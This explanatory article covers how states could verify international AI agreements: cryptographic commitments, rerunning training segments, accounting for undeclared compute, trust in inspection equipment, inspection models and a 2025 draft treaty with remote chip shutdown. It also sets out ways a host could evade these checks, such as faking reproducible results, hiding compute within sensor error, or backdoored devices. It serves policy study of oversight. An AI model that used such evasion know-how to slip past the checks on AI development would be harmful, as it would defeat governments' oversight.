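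The host would then encrypt the original data and send it to a second data centre in a neutral country. Machines there would recalculate the strings and compare them with those the inspector holds. If they match, the machines would run the inspector's tests on the data, for example to confirm that training used fewer operations than the agreed limit. Both governments would learn only the result. The test questions would also stay secret, because a host that knew them could train its model to pass.

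The commitments could come from security features in recent Nvidia chips or from special networking equipment that records everything passing through it. If the two ran side by side, a host would have to defeat both to cheat. The networking equipment needs more development, and Nvidia did not design the security features of its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The method works only for rules that a computer can check. Harack and colleagues doubt that it would work for AI that uses the internet while it runs, because data could enter or leave through the connection.

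If the automatic tests gave an unclear answer, a human assessor could examine the data inside the neutral data centre and report only yes or no. Because the assessor's memory can't be wiped afterwards, in the most sensitive cases they might have to live and work in isolation for years. The report considers this unworkable in most situations.

Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement that relies less on the host's chips. The inspecting side would supply and operate a small cluster of computers, while the host would control the building's communications and supervise the cluster's use. The cluster would rerun randomly chosen segments of the host's declared work and check that the results were about the same. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector reruns n of them,

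chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the host has faked 5% of its segments, rerunning 60 gives the inspector about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake, whether the training run has 6,000 segments or 60,000. Checking a large run can therefore require rerunning only a small fraction of it. This calculation assumes that a fake always fails when rerun. A host might be able to design data or code that makes a false result reproducible, and researchers have no complete defence against this yet.

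Rerunning also cannot detect work that the host never declared. For this, Baker and colleagues propose a kind of bookkeeping that resembles nuclear safeguards:

undeclared computing = total computing measured − declared computing

Sensors would estimate the total computing work from power use and other physical signs, so a small percentage error could hide a lot of work. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the estimate were 5% too low, the host could conceal 360,000 chip-hours, enough for roughly 5 × 10²³ operations if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so at that rate a host could hide a training run of that size in under seven months. Baker and colleagues accept that such sensors suit an agreement that can tolerate a small undeclared share. That share becomes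 harder to tolerate as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

Interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work need little new technology. Hundreds of people usually work on a leading model (OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini), and keeping so many people quiet is hard. But many governments would see a foreign programme that rewards their citizens for reporting secrets as recruiting spies. Such a programme would also work better in countries where employees can speak safely, so the same rules would expose some states more than others.

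Harack and colleagues think that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain very difficult to verify, which is discouraging for the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. Rules on civilian data centres offer an excluded state a better prospect. The state would keep its models and run its own machines, and it would reveal less than Chinese audit firms did in 2022, when American inspectors read their complete working papers.

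### The equipment problem

All these methods depend on devices that one side has reason to distrust. If the host supplies a device, the inspector may fear that the host has altered it to hide violations. If the inspector supplies it, the host may fear that the inspector will use it to steal secrets or sabotage the data centre.

AI chips are the hardest devices to trust. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine them all without destroying the chip. Even then, the next chip might be different. The security features on commercial chips also have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's in 2020, despite its high security rating. Chinese inspectors therefore could not rule out a backdoor in an Nvidia chip, and American inspectors would have the same difficulty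 with a Chinese one. Both reports suggest using separate devices placed near the chips, because these can be simpler and engineers can add them to existing data centres.

One remedy is to publish a simple design, so that both governments and independent experts can search it for hidden functions. Harack and colleagues suggest paying prizes to people who find flaws. This would particularly help states that lack the expertise to examine the equipment themselves. If the chip were made with an older manufacturing process, engineers could also check the finished product against the published design, but it would be slower. The lower speed hardly matters in a power sensor but matters a great deal in a device that has to read the traffic between AI chips. The most thorough devices of this kind would also require changes to networking hardware whose designs are company secrets.

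Building the devices jointly would give each side a veto over the design, as in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, but it would take longer and reveal more. Joint production of the most advanced chips would expose the trade secrets of Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them, and the companies' governments would resist this. It is more realistic for simple devices made in older factories.

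The two sides could also choose devices at random and take them apart, which is likely to detect widespread tampering but could easily miss a single altered device. Suppose one side supplies 10,000 devices and has secretly altered 100 of them. If the other side dismantles 300, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, but it destroys those 300 devices and has to examine them all. If only one device is altered, the chance of finding it falls to 3%, and one may be enough to steal the secrets or hide the violation.

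If neither side trusts the other's equipment, each could install its own. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of two independently designed devices that record the same traffic and must produce identical commitments, with only the host's device keeping a readable copy. This doubles the equipment, and a mismatch would show that something was wrong but not whose device was at fault. A third device from a neutral supplier would help identify the faulty one.

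Cost may decide which remedies governments choose. According to Baker and colleagues, precise checks might need a device for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions. One device per rack of servers would be much cheaper but less accurate. Replacing insecure AI chips would cost even more, about $120 billion for 4 million H100s. A state that did not write the agreement would want to know who would pay, especially if the limits mainly reflected someone else's idea of safety.

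### Joint research and Chinese scientists

Developing this equipment together could build trust before any treaty exists. Work on verification devices for the 1987 missile treaty began years before the two sides signed it. Harack and colleagues want governments to let academics from different countries discuss verification now, so that they already share an understanding of the problems if negotiations start. A Chinese engineer who has helped to design a sensor is better placed than an American diplomat to assure Beijing that the sensor is not a spying device.

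Joint research can also pass on capabilities. Engineers who learn how to protect a shared data centre from foreign intelligence services can use the same methods at home, and tests for dangerous abilities can show a rival which abilities are within reach. The United States once shared the technology of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, so they made Soviet weapons safer without making them more powerful. Seals, cameras and cryptographic commitments can likewise be shared without making a rival's AI more powerful, but chip design and advanced model testing cannot. American law already restricts the riskier kind of cooperation, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign researcher can require an export licence.

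Some prominent Chinese scientists support joint work on AI verification. Harack and colleagues note that Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan took part in a 2024 dialogue in Venice alongside Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The participants stressed the need for verification and called for research on ways for states to check safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states. They wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund this research so that it would be independent.

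This is evidence that influential people in China find the idea of verification acceptable. It is weaker evidence about the Chinese government, because the scientists did not speak for it, and it does not show that the scientists would accept any particular treaty. Their call for research in many countries suggests that they would rather help design the checks than receive a finished version.

### Who would inspect whom

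The country that hosts the neutral data centre could seize it by force. Harack and colleagues suggest building several in different countries, so that no host could gain concessions by threatening to close one. They also suggest that each side might keep the right to erase the machines' memory in an emergency. Finding neutral hosts could be harder than the report implies. Since November 2026 the United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, and a data centre that depends on those licences is not fully neutral between the United States and China.

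The inspectors also need an employer. Several models exist in other fields.

| Model | Who checks | Existing example | Position of a state that did not write the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection | Rival governments | US-Soviet missile treaties | Equal to the others, if it can afford its own inspectors |
| International agency | Staff of a common body | IAEA | Depends on its influence over the agency |
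| Certification | National regulators, which an international body assesses | Civil aviation | Keeps foreigners away from most secrets but needs a competent regulator |
| Peer review | Experts from other member states | Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering | Sends inspectors as well as receiving them |

Harack and colleagues expect inspecting states to prefer direct checks, which give more reliable information, and host states to prefer going through a national regulator, which can withhold their most important secrets. They do not recommend a model. ABACC combines mutual inspection with inspection by an international agency, and it helped bring in two states that had refused a treaty written by others.

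In nuclear arms control, the strongest states have usually inspected each other and left an agency to inspect everyone else. American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years after START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 1994. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, but it has spent far less effort on the nuclear powers than on other states. Chemical weapons are the main exception. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 former production plants, and a single international agency inspects them in powerful and weak states alike. These figures come only from treaties that states accepted, so they cannot show which model would have persuaded the states that refused.

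Weaker states also depend on stronger ones for intelligence. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. They suggest that a third country could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. That works as long as the two powers remain rivals, but it would give the third country little protection if they agreed to overlook each other's violations while enforcing the rules on everyone else.

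### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most complete draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much more intelligent than humans, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an example for negotiators to change, and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

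Members would follow different rules according to the number of operations used to train a new model.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, monitoring and approval |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from specific exceptions |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and DeepSeek's V3 would have exceeded the ban's threshold by a factor of three. For models in the middle range, members would have to disclose their training code and data to the coalition's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing.

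The draft agreement would give members 120 days to move into declared facilities any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would update a register of these chips every 90 days and get approval before moving any. The draft bases the limit on how long a small group of chips would take to train a model. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

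Members would also have to ban research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips, while allowing work on applications such as medical diagnosis. The United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects and place auditors in some organisations.

The two powers would form an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. They could add other members or invite selected states to discussions, but would not have to do either. Other states would get a representative in the division that defines restricted research, but the Council could overrule the technical body that includes this division. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA board that oversees nuclear safeguards, which is generous, because that board has 35 members and no single state can veto its decisions.

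For a state such as Brazil, the agreement would be fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in that the United States and China would obey the same training limits as everyone else, whereas the recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons. It would be less fair in that a Brazilian university would need the consent of both an American and a Chinese official to train a medium-sized model, while Brazil would have no such say over American or Chinese universities. The Council must also approve challenge inspections, and its decisions generally require both founders to agree. If that rule covers inspections of the founders themselves, either could block an inspection of its own sites.

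The draft also mentions chips that the Council could switch off remotely if it could not verify how a member was using them. The Chinese government objected to remote shutdown in 2025, when the United States would have controlled it. Under the draft, China could presumably veto a decision to disable its own chips, but other members could not. Harack and colleagues describe an alternative in which several states hold parts of a digital key and vote on licences that let chips run. If every keyholder had to agree, each would have a veto, and the loss of one part of the key could stop all new licences. A majority rule would avoid this, but the other keyholders could then outvote the chip's owner.

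Some sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, could receive less intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues recognise that members might see this as unfair. The states with the most secret military computing, including both founders, would probably benefit most.

### Pressure on states outside the agreement

States that stayed out would find it hard to buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, because the draft presumes that the coalition will refuse such sales. The coalition would also control sales of other advanced chips to these states, and could stop them from renting chips in member countries. If a state outside the agreement tried to build the forbidden kind of AI, members could impose sanctions and then take stronger measures to disrupt the work. States that joined could keep using and making chips under supervision.

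The case for this pressure is that one country outside the agreement could defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would reach the same point within a couple of years. Waiting for the others to agree would also make enforcement harder, because better training methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year:

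operations needed after t years = operations needed now ÷ 3ᵗ

If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years. A country outside the agreement could then train it with far fewer chips, which would be easier to hide.

This argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or higher if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A government that thought the danger much smaller could reasonably see the agreement as two leading powers preventing others from catching up. That objection applies less to the draft than to American chip controls, because under the draft the United States would give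 up its lead too. But the agreement would still keep other countries behind the two founders, without the researchers and chip factories that the founders would retain.

The stronger objection is that the agreement needs willing members, and pressure might not produce them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, but that groups of fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. The coalition would need local police, tax officials and employees to look for the smaller groups. A government that joined only to keep its supply of chips could meet every deadline and still search half-heartedly, leaving American and Chinese inspectors to look for those groups with little local help.

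The history of nuclear safeguards offers some support to both sides. The Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted 191 parties, although it is unequal and began as a superpower draft. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. Most governments regard the treaty as a success because so few states did this. Scher and colleagues cannot accept the same record in an AI agreement, because they believe that a single failure could kill everyone.

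Some excluded states would have enough bargaining power to demand changes. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. The United States and China could not enforce a ban on chip sales without the Netherlands and South Korea, much as the superpowers could not get a satisfactory nuclear treaty without West Germany. Scher and colleagues say that states with particular leverage might join the Council. Countries with many potential AI users but no essential factories, such as Kenya or Indonesia, would have much less bargaining power.

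The agreement could also take effect in stages, starting with measures to share information and build confidence. This would give other governments time to influence the text before the strict limits applied. But delay could make verification more intrusive. Scher and colleagues designed their checks for a period when running existing models did little to advance AI research, and warn that once models could substantially automate that research, controls would have to cover the everyday use of AI as well as its training. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was already helping to build its successors. If he is right, states that accept the agreement later may have to open much more of their computing to inspection than the 2025 draft would require.
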